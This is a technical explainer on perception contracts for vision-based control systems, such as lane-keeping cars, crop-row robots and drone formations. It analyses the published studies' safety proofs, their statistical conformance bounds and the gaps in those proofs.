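# What published perception contracts for vision-based control systems certify

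## How a perception contract links a camera to a safety proof

A vision-based control system is a machine that uses camera images to estimate its own state and steers by that estimate. Lane-keeping cars, robots that follow crop rows and experimental automatic landing systems all work this way. A neural network turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance from the lane centre, and a conventional control program turns those numbers into steering. Engineers have long known how to prove such control programs safe, but they have no comparable method for the network, and a proof about the control program means little if the network gives it the wrong numbers.

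A perception contract gets around this gap by stating a bound on how wrong the estimate may be in each situation. Engineers choose the bound so that the controller is provably safe as long as every estimate stays within it. *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) compares this to driving with a poor speedometer. A driver who knows that the needle is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. Arithmetic shows that this margin is wide enough, but the driver also relies on the needle never being off by more than 5, which arithmetic can't establish.

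### The control loop

Take a car on a straight lane. Its state x consists of its position and heading. For steering, the ground truth that matters is the distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller has direct access to neither. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, split the route from the true state to the next state into four functions:

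- The camera produces an image s(x, e), which depends on the state x and on environment parameters e such as light level, road surface and type of lane marking.
- The perception module h turns the image into an estimate z, here a pair of numbers for d and ψ. (Some papers call z a "percept" or an "observation".)
- The controller g picks a steering angle g(z). In their car the angle is ψ + arctan(K·d/v), up to the steering limit, where v is the speed and K is a constant that sets how hard the car corrects.
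- The dynamics f give the next state from the current state and the steering angle.

Together they form a loop:

x_next = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

The dynamics f and the controller g can be analyzed mathematically, since f is three lines of trigonometry and g is a short program. But nobody knows every environment parameter that affects an image from the camera s, or exactly how each one affects it, and Hsieh and colleagues concluded that it "does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about" s.

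This also prevents us from proving the network correct by itself. Such a proof would need to specify the car's true position for every image, and nobody can write down which images go with which positions. A car 40 centimetres right of centre might produce a picture of wet asphalt, a faded line under a low sun, or a truck's shadow. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, put the number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power 1,800,000. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, described the set of images that belongs to each true state as impossible to characterise formally. Existing tools for verifying neural networks mostly prove that small changes to the pixels do not change the output much. A network with that property could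 still place the car half a metre from its true position.

The whole system must keep the car between the lines, which is easy to state as a requirement. A perception contract is derived by working backwards from that requirement.

### The contract and its two conditions

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that perception may report, without referring to pixels. The contract relates the estimate to the true state, which the network never receives. It is therefore not an input-output contract for the network, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) stress in the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, and network verification tools cannot check it.

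Let R be a set of safe states, for instance all states in which the car is inside its lane, and let E be the range of environments under consideration. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions in a form that comes to this:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in E, the estimate h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) lies in R.

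Conformance concerns only the camera and the network, while correctness concerns only steering and physics. Correctness must hold for every estimate in the set, even if the network produces the worst one each time.

Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, every network conforms, but correctness fails if even one of those estimates would steer the car off the road. Correctness is easiest to satisfy when M(x) contains only the true value, but then no real network conforms.

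The main theorem is that if the car starts in R and both conditions hold, it never leaves R. This makes R an invariant. The proof is by induction. If the car's state x is in R at some step, the estimate lies in M(x) by conformance, and any estimate in M(x) leads to a next state in R by correctness. Since the car starts in R, it stays in R at every step.

Astorga and colleagues prove a slightly richer version, in which f is explicitly a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Their theorem also assumes, as is common in control engineering, that the model covers everything the real vehicle can do, such as skids up to a certain size.

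In *Refining Perception Contracts*, a study of aircraft landing and drone racing, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use another version, which requires conformance on a set that contains every state the real system can reach. They acknowledge that this looks circular, because the reachable states depend on the errors that the contract is supposed to limit. They argue that a rough overestimate of the reachable set is enough to start with, and that the contract can then be used to prove a much tighter bound. The invariant version avoids the problem because its induction never needs conformance outside R.

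In every version, the theorem is conditional on perception conforming to the contract, and most of the difficulty lies in that condition. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state more generally that a guarantee proved about a model carries over to the real machine only if the proof's assumptions hold there. They surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified. Popular accounts can also omit the condition at first. Quanta wrote that a team at the University of Illinois had "managed to prove the safety of lane-tracking capabilities for cars". The team had proved that the car is safe if its perception conforms, a condition the article gives a few paragraphs later.

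### A worked example

A toy version with invented numbers shows where an error limit comes from. Let x be a single number, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre (negative means left). The car may drift 1 metre either way before a wheel crosses the line, so R is the interval from −1 to 1. At each step the controller reads the estimate z and shifts the car back by half of it. A crosswind w can push the car by up to 0.2 metres either way. Then:

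x_next = x − 0.5z + w

With perfect perception, z equals x, and the car is never more than 0.7 metres from the centre after a step. This is within the safety limit, and the contract defines how much perception error is permitted within the remaining margin.

For the car to stay in its lane whatever the wind does, x − 0.5z must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Solving for z gives the largest possible contract, which requires z to lie between 2x − 1.6 and 2x + 1.6.

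| True position x (m) | Allowed estimates z (m) | Allowed error z − x (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 | −1.6 to +1.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 2.6 | −1.1 to +2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 to 3.4 | −0.7 to +2.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.6 to +2.6 |

Near the right-hand line, the car can safely overestimate its offset by a lot, since that only produces a strong correction towards the middle. Underestimating it is dangerous. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern in their lane-tracking vehicle, where the invariant allows more error in mid-lane than at the edge. A single symmetric limit for the whole lane has to be based on the worst case, which is 0.6 metres. That limit is L − D/k, where L is the lane's half-width, D is the maximum push and k is the gain, which is at most 1. Halving the gain from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the limit from 0.6 metres to 0.2. The limit therefore depends on the controller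 and the lane, and cannot be determined from the network's accuracy.

Suppose the car is at 0.9 metres and glare leads the perception module to report −0.3, slightly left of centre, when the contract requires at least 0.2. The controller shifts the car 0.15 metres further right, to 1.05 in still air and up to 1.25 in wind. This one bad estimate puts the car over the line. In mid-lane, the same error of 1.2 metres would have moved the car to 0.6, or 0.8 with the wind, still within its lane.

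Violating the contract removes the proof of safety, but it doesn't prove that the car will crash. For example, an estimate of 0.1 at the same spot also breaks the contract, yet the car leaves the lane only if the wind pushes it outwards by more than 0.15 metres.

The example also shows why conformance has to hold at every step. If 999 of 1,000 images give estimates inside the contract and the remaining one is the glare at 0.9 metres, the car has still left its lane. A conformance rate of 99.9% is useful information, but the theorem applies only if every estimate conforms. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, warn against reading such a rate as the probability that the system is safe. That conclusion requires knowing how the sampling distribution relates to the states and environments that the car actually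 meets.

The choice of invariant also affects which estimates the contract allows. Suppose the engineer requires the car not only to stay in the lane but also never to be further from the centre than it was one step before. In still air, at x = 0.05, the allowed estimates shrink to the range from 0 to 0.2. At the exact centre, the only allowed estimate is 0. Astorga and colleagues point out that an over-strict invariant of this kind can rule out any usable contract even when the car is safe, and they impose the requirement only at some distance from the centre.

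### Different meanings of the term

The papers do not agree on what a perception contract is. Astorga and colleagues define it as any rule on pairs of ground truth and estimate that preserves the invariant. A contract is therefore correct by definition, but it can be complete and fully proved even if a given network does not obey it.

Li, Yang and colleagues build both conditions into the definition, so a rule counts as a contract only if the actual perception module conforms to it. By that standard, it is doubtful that anyone has a perception contract for a real camera. They write that observers (their word for perception modules) are "unlikely to be perfectly conformant" in real environments, and they instead construct rules with a high measured conformance rate. The looser definition seems better for comparing studies because it separates what researchers proved from what they measured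 on samples.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, keep both conditions but redefine correctness using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state. If this measure always decreases, the system converges. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, reverse the contract, so that it takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the ground truth with high probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) covers the same loop of sensing, perception, control and dynamics, but refers to an "abstraction" of perception instead of a contract. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) also used the term "abstraction", and acknowledged in a footnote that they could not guarantee conformance for the abstractions they built.

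### Where the idea came from

Perception contracts rely on assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for verifying a large system one part at a time. If one part satisfies a property P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and the surroundings do satisfy A, then the whole system satisfies P. A vision-based system divides naturally into the controller and dynamics on one side and the camera and network on the other, and *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides it this way. Conformance is then the claim that the camera and network satisfy A.

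In a 2018 white paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed contracts for the components of vehicles containing neural networks. In their example, a car must stop at a red light. The contract for the conventional part was that the car stops within three seconds once the network outputs "red". For the network, they proposed grouping similar training images into clusters and verifying for each cluster that every nearby image receives the same label. Mitra and colleagues note in their survey that this contract, which is about pixels, is guaranteed to hold but may not be enough to make the whole system safe. A perception contract does ensure the system's safety if it holds, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

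Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, came closer to the later form. They replaced the perception module with a simple model that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state. They then searched a simulator for unsafe runs (counterexamples), used those runs to correct the model, redesigned the controller for the corrected model, and repeated. In a poster on the work, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia report that the fifth round produced a lane-keeping controller with no known counterexample. The search stops after a fixed number of attempts, so this result is evidence of safety but doesn't prove it. Mitra and colleagues count these models as a variant of perception contracts and describe them as over-approximations, meaning that they cover everything perception might output, but the 2019 paper says that a guaranteed over-approximation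 was not the aim.

Most work under the name "perception contract" comes from one group, led by Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, speaking to Quanta, credited the group with introducing the idea. Mitra co-wrote both papers by Hsieh's teams, the 2023 paper by Astorga and colleagues, the two landing papers and the work on inverse contracts. The main overview of the field is also by people who helped develop it, since Mitra wrote the 2025 survey with Păsăreanu and Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, a co-author of the counterexample-guided work.

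## Lane keeping with error limits derived from the controller

In their 2022 lane-keeping study, Hsieh and colleagues used the controller to determine how wrong a perception estimate could be before the steering moved the car further off course. The network's output determines only the centre of the set of permitted estimates. They then sampled images and counted how many estimates fell inside the set. Correctness therefore holds by construction for estimates inside the set, and the only uncertainty is whether the network's estimates conform.

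### The car and what it must do

The vehicle is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, in the Gazebo simulator. It drives at a constant speed v of 2.8 metres per second along a straight lane 4 metres wide and corrects its steering ten times a second. The images go to LaneNet, a neural network that marks which pixels of a 512 by 256 image belong to lane lines. Further code fits curves through those pixels, projects them onto a view from above and calculates the offset d and the angle ψ. The Stanley controller then sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(K·d/v), with K = 0.45 and a limit of about 35°.

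The car starts up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre, pointing up to 15° away from the lane direction. It becomes unsafe if the middle of its front axle gets more than 2 metres from the centre. To rule this out, Hsieh and colleagues use an error measure that works as a Lyapunov function:

V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians

The error limits come from requiring that V never rise from one step to the next. At the worst starting point V is √(1.2² + 0.262²), or about 1.23, so a car that meets the requirement never gets more than 1.23 metres off centre. That leaves 0.77 metres for half the car's width. Hsieh's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023), explains more carefully than the paper does that if V never rises, every set of states of the form "V is at most c" is an invariant.

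### How the algorithm finds the limit

The algorithm first divides the range of starting states into rectangular cells. It splits the offset into 8 bands of 0.3 metres and the heading into 5, 10 or 20 bands, which makes 40, 80 or 160 cells. It leaves out position along the road because the road is straight.

For each cell, the researchers ran LaneNet on simulated images and used linear regression to fit a matrix A and vector b so that A·z* + b approximates LaneNet's average estimate when the ground truth is z*. The fit accounts for systematic bias, so if LaneNet tends to place the car 10 centimetres too far left in some cell, the contract's set shifts left too.

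The radius comes next. An optimisation program, Gurobi, searches all states x in the cell and all conceivable estimates z for the harmful estimate closest to the fitted average:

minimise ‖z − (A·z* + b)‖ subject to x_next = f(x, g(z)) and V(x_next) > V(x)

The radius r is slightly smaller than this minimum. Gurobi also returns a bound on how far its answer may be from the true minimum, and the algorithm subtracts this bound so that numerical error cannot make the radius too large. If no harmful estimate exists, the radius is infinite and the contract permits any estimate. The computation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell on average, and about 20 minutes for the finest grid.

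The contract for the cell is then a disc of radius r around the fitted average. The disc combines metres and radians, so a radius of 0.1 permits an error of 10 centimetres in offset, 5.7° in heading, or smaller errors in both. The same radius applies to every state in the cell, so the state that tolerates the least error determines it. Smaller cells help for that reason, and also because a straight-line fit matches LaneNet more closely over a short range.

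As a last step, Hsieh and colleagues used CBMC, a tool that searches C code for violations of a stated property, to check that the result holds for the controller's actual code. They replaced the camera and the network with a function that may return any estimate in the disc, and CBMC confirmed that none of these estimates makes V rise. This check catches differences between the mathematics and the program. For instance, the formula divides by the speed, so the code uses a library function that also handles a speed of zero.

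The contract would be correct however inaccurate LaneNet was, even if the network output random numbers, though it would then violate the contract. The proof relies on a model of the car, which consists of three equations for a vehicle rolling without skidding on a straight road. In their later landing study, Li and colleagues describe the dynamics in the group's earlier lane-keeping work as relatively simple.

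### What 300 images per cell can show

To measure conformance, the researchers drew offsets and headings uniformly within each cell. They used six environments, combining roads of two, four or six lanes with day or dawn light. Each cell got at least 300 images, or at least 48,000 for the finest grid. The share of estimates inside the disc is the cell's measured conformance rate, which the paper calls "empirical precision".

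A measured rate can exceed the true rate by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens: with N independent images, the chance that the measured rate is too high by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

With N = 300 and δ = 0.1, t is 0.062. So for any one cell chosen in advance, the true rate is, with 90% confidence, at least the measured rate minus 0.062.

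Hsieh and colleagues give that margin. But anyone who picks out the best cells from a map of 160 is relying on many bounds together, and if each bound may fail one time in ten, up to 16 of the 160 could be wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability among the cells, so that each bound gets δ = 0.1/160. The same formula then gives t = √(ln 1600 / 600), or about 0.111. Bringing the joint margin back to 0.062 would take about 960 images per cell.

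| Measured rate in a cell | True rate at least, for one cell | True rate at least, for all 160 cells at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| 95% | 88.8% | 83.9% |
| 90% | 83.8% | 78.9% |

Even if every image in a cell conforms, the joint bound does not exceed 90%, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rates near 100%. For 300 conforming images out of 300, an exact binomial calculation gives a true rate of at least 99.2% for one cell, or 97.6% with the correction for 160 cells. The safety theorem requires exactly 100%, and no number of images brings the bound that high.

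### Where LaneNet stays within the limit

On the finest grid, several cells had measured rates above 90%. Rates rose as the cells shrank, and rose again when the researchers tested on the two-lane road alone, because LaneNet's estimates vary less there. But rates were near zero around the lane centre and low in two corners of the map, where the car is far to one side and pointing away from the centre.

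The failure at the centre comes from the over-strict requirement, as in the toy example. A car in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead has V = 0, so any steering raises V. The only harmless estimates are those whose offset and heading errors cancel exactly in the steering rule, and harmful ones lie right next to them. Every cell that touches this point therefore has a radius of zero, whatever the network does. Where LaneNet has a bias, the fitted average may be a harmful estimate, and then the contract permits no estimates. Hsieh and colleagues note that this matters little in practice, because a centred car is in no danger. But it affects how to read the map, because the controller steers the car towards the centre, and so a car that drives well spends most of its time in the cells where the network almost never conforms.

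The location of the blind spot depends on the error measure. In the 2021 version of the study, Hsieh and colleagues tried two alternatives to V. When the error was only the distance from the centre, low rates appeared in a band along the whole centre line. When it was the controller's steering expression, they appeared in a diagonal band where offset and heading cancel out.

The researchers relaxed the requirement that V never rise, allowing it to rise as long as it stays at or below 1.27. Hsieh's thesis explains that the limit has to be at least 1.23 to include every starting state, and below 2 to exclude every unsafe one. Under this rule, no single estimate can push V over the limit from the exact centre, since even full steering lock moves the car only 16 centimetres sideways and turns it 5° in one step. The low rates around the centre disappeared, but the rates in the two corners stayed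 poor.

Hsieh and colleagues attribute the failures in the corners to truly unsafe states there, but LaneNet is the likelier cause, since its estimates may be badly off when the car faces the edge of its lane. Under their published constants, when the car is 1.2 metres off centre and pointing 15° outwards, V falls from 1.23 to 1.16 in one step with a perfect estimate. If the fitted average matches the truth, the strict requirement gives these cells a radius of about 0.17, which allows a heading error of almost 10°. The opposite corners, where the car points inwards, get nearly the same radius, and the researchers report no such failure there.

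The grid scales poorly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that perception estimates. The researchers also tried 32 larger parts, bounded by quadrants and by levels of the error measure, and saw the same pattern. They suggested cells of unequal size as a further improvement. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose uneven regions, but its error bounds come from the observed errors and not from what the controller tolerates.

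Hsieh and colleagues also ran 50 driving simulations of 3 seconds each, starting between 0.6 and 0.9 metres off centre with headings within 3°. In one version, LaneNet supplied the estimates. In another, the simulator picked a random estimate from the contract's set at every step, using the coarsest grid. The average error over time was similar in both, and the researchers conclude that the contract closely approximates the real system "on average". That conclusion is fair, but an average over runs of about 8 metres is weak evidence for a safety argument about worst cases. The starting states also avoid the two bad corners, and a random estimate from the set is a much easier test than the worst one, which the proof has to cover.

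### Is the system safe where coverage passes 90%?

In their introduction, Hsieh and colleagues report that for parts of the state space the true rate exceeds 90% with a probability of at least 0.9. From this they infer that the car as a whole is safe in those parts, since the contract probably covers everything the network does there. They later warn against reading the rate as a probability of system-level safety. The thesis also contains both passages.

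The warning is right, and the claim in the introduction is too strong. In a cell with a 90% rate, one test image in ten falls outside the contract, so the contract probably doesn't cover everything the network does there. The car takes ten estimates a second, so if its images resembled the samples, about one estimate a second would fall outside the contract in such a cell.

Calling parts of the state space safe is also hard to justify, because the proof works by induction over steps and each step can carry the car into another cell. A car that starts 0.9 metres from the centre, in a cell with high coverage, soon reaches the centre, where the strict contract covers almost nothing. High coverage in the starting cell therefore supports a claim only about the next step.

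The reported results are not enough to support even the statistical half of the claim. The paper describes its best cells as "over 90 percent", but by its formula, a cell's measured rate must be at least 96.2% to conclude with 90% confidence that its true rate exceeds 90%. An exact calculation would lower that threshold to about 93%.

The high rates show only that, in those cells and under six simulated environments, most of LaneNet's errors are small enough for the controller to absorb. This can help engineers see where to improve the network, and the researchers recommend the maps for this purpose too. The group's later work has not proved conformance either. In 2026 Miao and colleagues still describe conformance as something to validate empirically, because perception depends on the environment in complex ways.

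### Headings beyond the sampled range

V stays below about 1.23, but it combines offset and heading, so a car at the lane centre could point 1.23 radians, or about 70°, away from the lane direction without exceeding that value. The images cover headings only up to 15°, and the contract has no cells beyond that. If the car can leave this range, the induction does not cover its next step.

Neither the paper nor the thesis works out whether it can, but the published constants are enough to do so. With perfect estimates, the car stays inside both limits because its offset shrinks at every step. At 1.2 metres off centre, the Stanley controller aims for a course of 10.9° towards the centre, and it aims for smaller angles nearer the centre. If the car points further inwards than the target angle, the controller steers it back.

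The car can get out with the errors that the contract permits. This can happen if the car is at an offset of 1.2 metres, pointing 15° towards the centre, and the offset estimate is right but the network reports too small an angle. When the angle error exceeds 4.1°, the reported angle is less than 10.9°, and the controller turns the car further inwards when it should be straightening it out.

| Heading estimate too small by | Heading after one step | Offset after one step | V after one step (1.23 before) |
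|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 14.3° | 1.15 m | 1.17 |
| 4.1° | 15.0° | 1.13 m | 1.16 |
| 8° | 15.6° | 1.11 m | 1.14 |

V falls in every row, and it falls faster when the error is larger, because the car cuts in more steeply and reduces its offset faster. The requirement therefore allows these estimates, and so does the disc. The disc's radius depends on the nearest harmful estimate, which in this corner is one that turns the car too far outwards. If the fitted average matches the truth, that estimate is about 9° to 10° away, depending on the grid. A disc allows the same error in both directions, so an 8° error then satisfies the contract and takes the car to a heading where nobody sampled an image.

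The contract therefore does not keep the car inside the sampled range. One could look for a smaller invariant inside that range. The largest set of the form "V is at most c" that fits has c = 0.26, which means the car is within 26 centimetres of the centre and 15° of straight ahead. However, the measured rates are close to zero in that region.

The relaxed requirement has the same problem, since V = 1.27 permits headings of up to 73°. At such angles the steering can reach its limit, and Hsieh and colleagues' argument that V never rises covers only steering below the limit. With their constants, a car 0.8 metres off centre and pointing 56.5° outwards goes from V = 1.2697 to V = 1.2708 in one step, even with perfect estimates. The excess is trivial, but it means the set V ≤ 1.27 is not quite invariant.

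None of this shows that the car would crash, since LaneNet may work just as well at 16° as at 15°. The gap also looks repairable by dropping V and requiring directly that the car stay within 1.2 metres and 15°. By the same arithmetic, this would limit the heading error to about 4° at the inward-pointing corners and allow larger errors elsewhere, with no blind spot at the centre. How often LaneNet would meet such a contract is unknown, because the published rates are for different discs.

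### The crop-row robot

Hsieh and colleagues applied the same algorithm to a small farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Its vision system, CropFollow, uses an 18-layer network to estimate the robot's offset and heading relative to the middle of the row. The robot moves at 1 metre per second in a gap 0.76 metres wide and corrects its course 20 times a second. It hits the corn if it strays more than 0.38 metres from the middle. The researchers also count headings beyond 30° as unsafe, because the network becomes highly inaccurate at those angles and the robot may not recover.

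They sampled offsets up to 0.228 metres and headings up to 30° in five simulated fields (three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco), using 25, 100 or 400 cells. The map resembled the car's, with higher rates in smaller cells and low rates around the equilibrium and in two corners. With 300 images per cell, the joint margin for 400 cells would be about 0.118. The result suggests that the method carries over to a different vehicle and network. Astorga and colleagues later also studied a car and a crop-row robot.

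The safety argument is weaker here than for the car, because the robot's error measure is the controller's steering expression, |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, which is zero whenever offset and heading cancel out. A robot right up against the corn but pointing 2° back towards the middle has an error of zero, so keeping the error from rising doesn't by itself keep the robot in the row. With the published constants, a robot that starts in the middle and points 10° outwards can reach the corn in about 2.5 seconds without the error rising, if it turns back by about 2° on the way. The stated proof doesn't rule out such a run, though the discs may well do so, since they are often stricter than the requirement.

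### A formation of drones

The group also applied the idea to swarms of drones in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022). The drones estimate their relative positions by matching features in pictures of the ground below. The contract requires the estimated and true positions to round to the same point on a grid whose spacing grows with distance. If the contract holds, the drones provably reach the target formation and, from suitable starting positions, keep a safe distance from one another.

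To choose the grid spacing, the researchers sampled 10,000 relative positions at distances of 2 to 20 metres and picked the spacing that covered 99% or 90% of the estimates. They got the 99% rate by setting aside the worst 1% of these estimates, not by testing on new images. Fog quickly widened the errors, and in thick fog the required spacing was too coarse for the proof of safe separation. For a different analysis of such formations, with error bounds that depend on distance, Hsieh reports ten simulated flights per formation and fog level. The drones stayed within the predicted distances, but in dense fog the predicted range can grow so wide that it no longer rules out a collision.

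## Lane keeping with logical rules learned from labelled images

A disc is a poor fit when errors are harmful in only one direction. Its radius stops at the nearest harmful estimate, so it also excludes harmless estimates on the opposite side. Astorga and colleagues replaced the discs with logical rules, which can describe regions of almost any shape. They kept the simulated GEM car, LaneNet and the Stanley controller, but had the controller correct the steering 20 times a second instead of ten.

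Their invariant uses the same error measure V = √(d² + ψ²), with a threshold ρ:

V(next state) ≤ max(V(current state), ρ)

With ρ = 0, V must never rise, as the earlier study required. With ρ = 1, V can rise as long as it ends at or below 1. Below, an estimate is harmful if acting on it could break the condition on V, and harmless otherwise.

### How the learner and the solver work together

The researchers generated 24,144 simulated images, with the same offsets, headings, roads and lighting as in the earlier study. They ran LaneNet on each image and recorded the ground truth beside the estimate. The optimisation program Gurobi then checked whether each estimate was harmful, which gave every pair a label. The researchers divided the offsets and headings into 40 regions and ran the following loop in each:

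1. A learner builds a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the true and estimated values. The tree must classify every labelled pair correctly.
2. Gurobi searches all the pairs that the tree accepts, including pairs that no image has produced, for one that breaks the invariant.
3. If Gurobi finds such a pair, the pair joins the data as a harmful example and the learner builds a new tree. If it finds none, the tree becomes the contract for that region.

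When all the images in a region gave harmless estimates, a tree that accepts everything classifies them correctly. The search therefore tends to start from a rule that accepts far too much, and counterexamples then narrow it.

Each test in the tree compares a sum or difference of values with a constant. In the two-feature version, the values are the errors in offset and heading. The four-feature version uses the true and estimated values, so the permitted error can change with the car's position inside a region. These simple tests keep Gurobi's search manageable, but they may be unable to express the curved boundaries of the largest possible contract, which contains every harmless pair. A learned tree covers only part of that contract, and the loop may fail to find a suitable tree.

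### One learned rule in plain words

Astorga and colleagues print one of the rules. It applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points about 6° to 9° back towards it:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132

Here y and θ are the true offset and heading. The estimates d and ψ have the opposite sign, so with perfect perception d = −y and ψ = −θ. The errors in offset and heading are therefore y + d and θ + ψ. In this region an error is positive if LaneNet places the car nearer the centre, or turned more sharply towards it, than it is, and either mistake weakens the correction.

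The rule adds the two errors, although one is in metres and the other in radians. If the total is below 0.163, the heading error must be less than 0.132 radians, or 7.6°. If the total is 0.415 or more, the rule rejects the estimate. Between those totals, the limit depends on where the car is. A car 1.2 metres out and pointing 5.7° inwards may have a heading error of up to 8.1°. For a car 0.9 metres out and pointing 7.4° inwards, LaneNet's heading error must be at least 12.5° in the other direction, which offsets the large error in position.

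There is no limit at all on errors that make the car steer harder towards the centre. LaneNet could report that the car is ten metres off course and the rule would accept it, because even full steering lock towards the centre lowers V or keeps it below 1 for that one step. No disc can express this. (Repeated errors of this kind could also turn the car past the 15° where the images stop, the problem that the discs had.)

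### Which regions received a contract

The paper calls a region safe if every training image in it gave a harmless estimate, and unsafe otherwise. The labels describe only these images. A region holds about 600 on average, and even if all 600 gave harmless estimates, the region's true rate of harmful estimates could be as high as 1 in 200, at a 95% confidence level.

Under the strict invariant, 22 regions were safe and 18 unsafe. Relaxing it to ρ = 1 removed the unsafe regions around the lane centre and left ten unsafe regions, where the car is far from the centre and pointing away from it. Astorga and colleagues attribute these to LaneNet, which often fails there and causes the controller to steer the car off the road, as some of the training images already show.

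| Invariant and speed | Features | Safe regions with a contract | Unsafe regions with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

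In an unsafe region, the contract only has to include the images whose estimates were harmless.

According to the paper's text, the relaxed four-feature setting also succeeded on all 30 safe regions at constant speed, but the paper's table gives 26. The lower number must come from the search, not from a lack of suitable contracts, because a contract that works at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second also works at 2.8. The fully successful setting averaged 321 seconds per safe region and 872 per unsafe one, and needed at most 141 rounds of the loop.

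For the crop-row robot, the researchers used 7,733 image pairs in 25 regions, 14 of them safe and 11 unsafe. With four features, the learner found a contract for all 25 regions. With two, it found contracts for every safe region but only four of the unsafe ones.

Astorga and colleagues also give a better safety argument for the robot than the earlier study, because they use a different error measure, V = √((3d + 0.75ψ)² + (2ψ)²). V is at most 1.02 for their starting states, and the relaxed invariant keeps it there. By direct calculation, every state with V at or below 1.02 is within 0.37 metres of the middle of the row and 29.4° of its direction. Both figures are just inside the safety limits of 0.38 metres and 30°, so the invariant implies safety.

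### What the 99.9% counts

To test the contracts on new images, the researchers simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds with LaneNet in control. Each drive yielded at least 400 pairs of ground-truth and estimated values. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts scored 99.9% in safe regions with either set of features. In unsafe regions, they scored 79.6% with two features and 88.6% with four. On 400 ten-second runs of the robot, they scored 100% in safe regions. In unsafe regions, they scored 83.3% with two features and 99.5% with four.

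The paper calls this score "precision", meaning the share of pairs that the contract classifies correctly by accepting a harmless estimate or rejecting a harmful one. Hsieh and colleagues had used the same word for the conformance rate, the share of estimates that fall inside the contract.

Precision and the conformance rate can differ widely. Suppose LaneNet makes 1,000 estimates in some region and 300 of them are harmful. The contract rejects those 300, along with 100 of the 700 harmless ones. It classifies 900 estimates correctly, for a precision of 90%, but only 600 lie inside it, so the conformance rate is 60%. If every estimate in a region were harmful, a contract that rejected them all would have a precision of 100% and a conformance rate of zero.

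A correct contract never accepts a harmful estimate, so its conformance rate equals its precision minus the share of harmful estimates. The published scores are therefore upper limits on the conformance rate. The difference is probably small in the safe regions, because none of the training images there gave a harmful estimate. It could be large in the unsafe regions, where a score of 88.6% is weak evidence of how often LaneNet conforms.

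The test drives have one advantage over images drawn evenly from each region, because they contain the states the car actually visits. But images taken a twentieth of a second apart look much alike, so the 320,000 or more pairs amount to far fewer independent samples. The safety theorem also requires a drive to stay inside the contracts from start to finish, and the researchers don't report how many drives did.

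### Trees against discs

Astorga and colleagues ran the earlier study's tool alongside their own, with the relaxed invariant and a constant speed of 2.8 metres per second. The training images showed one type of road, and the test images showed three.

| | Trees, 2 features | Trees, 4 features | Discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
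| Harmless training pairs included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| Harmless training pairs included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Average test score, safe regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Average test score, unsafe regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

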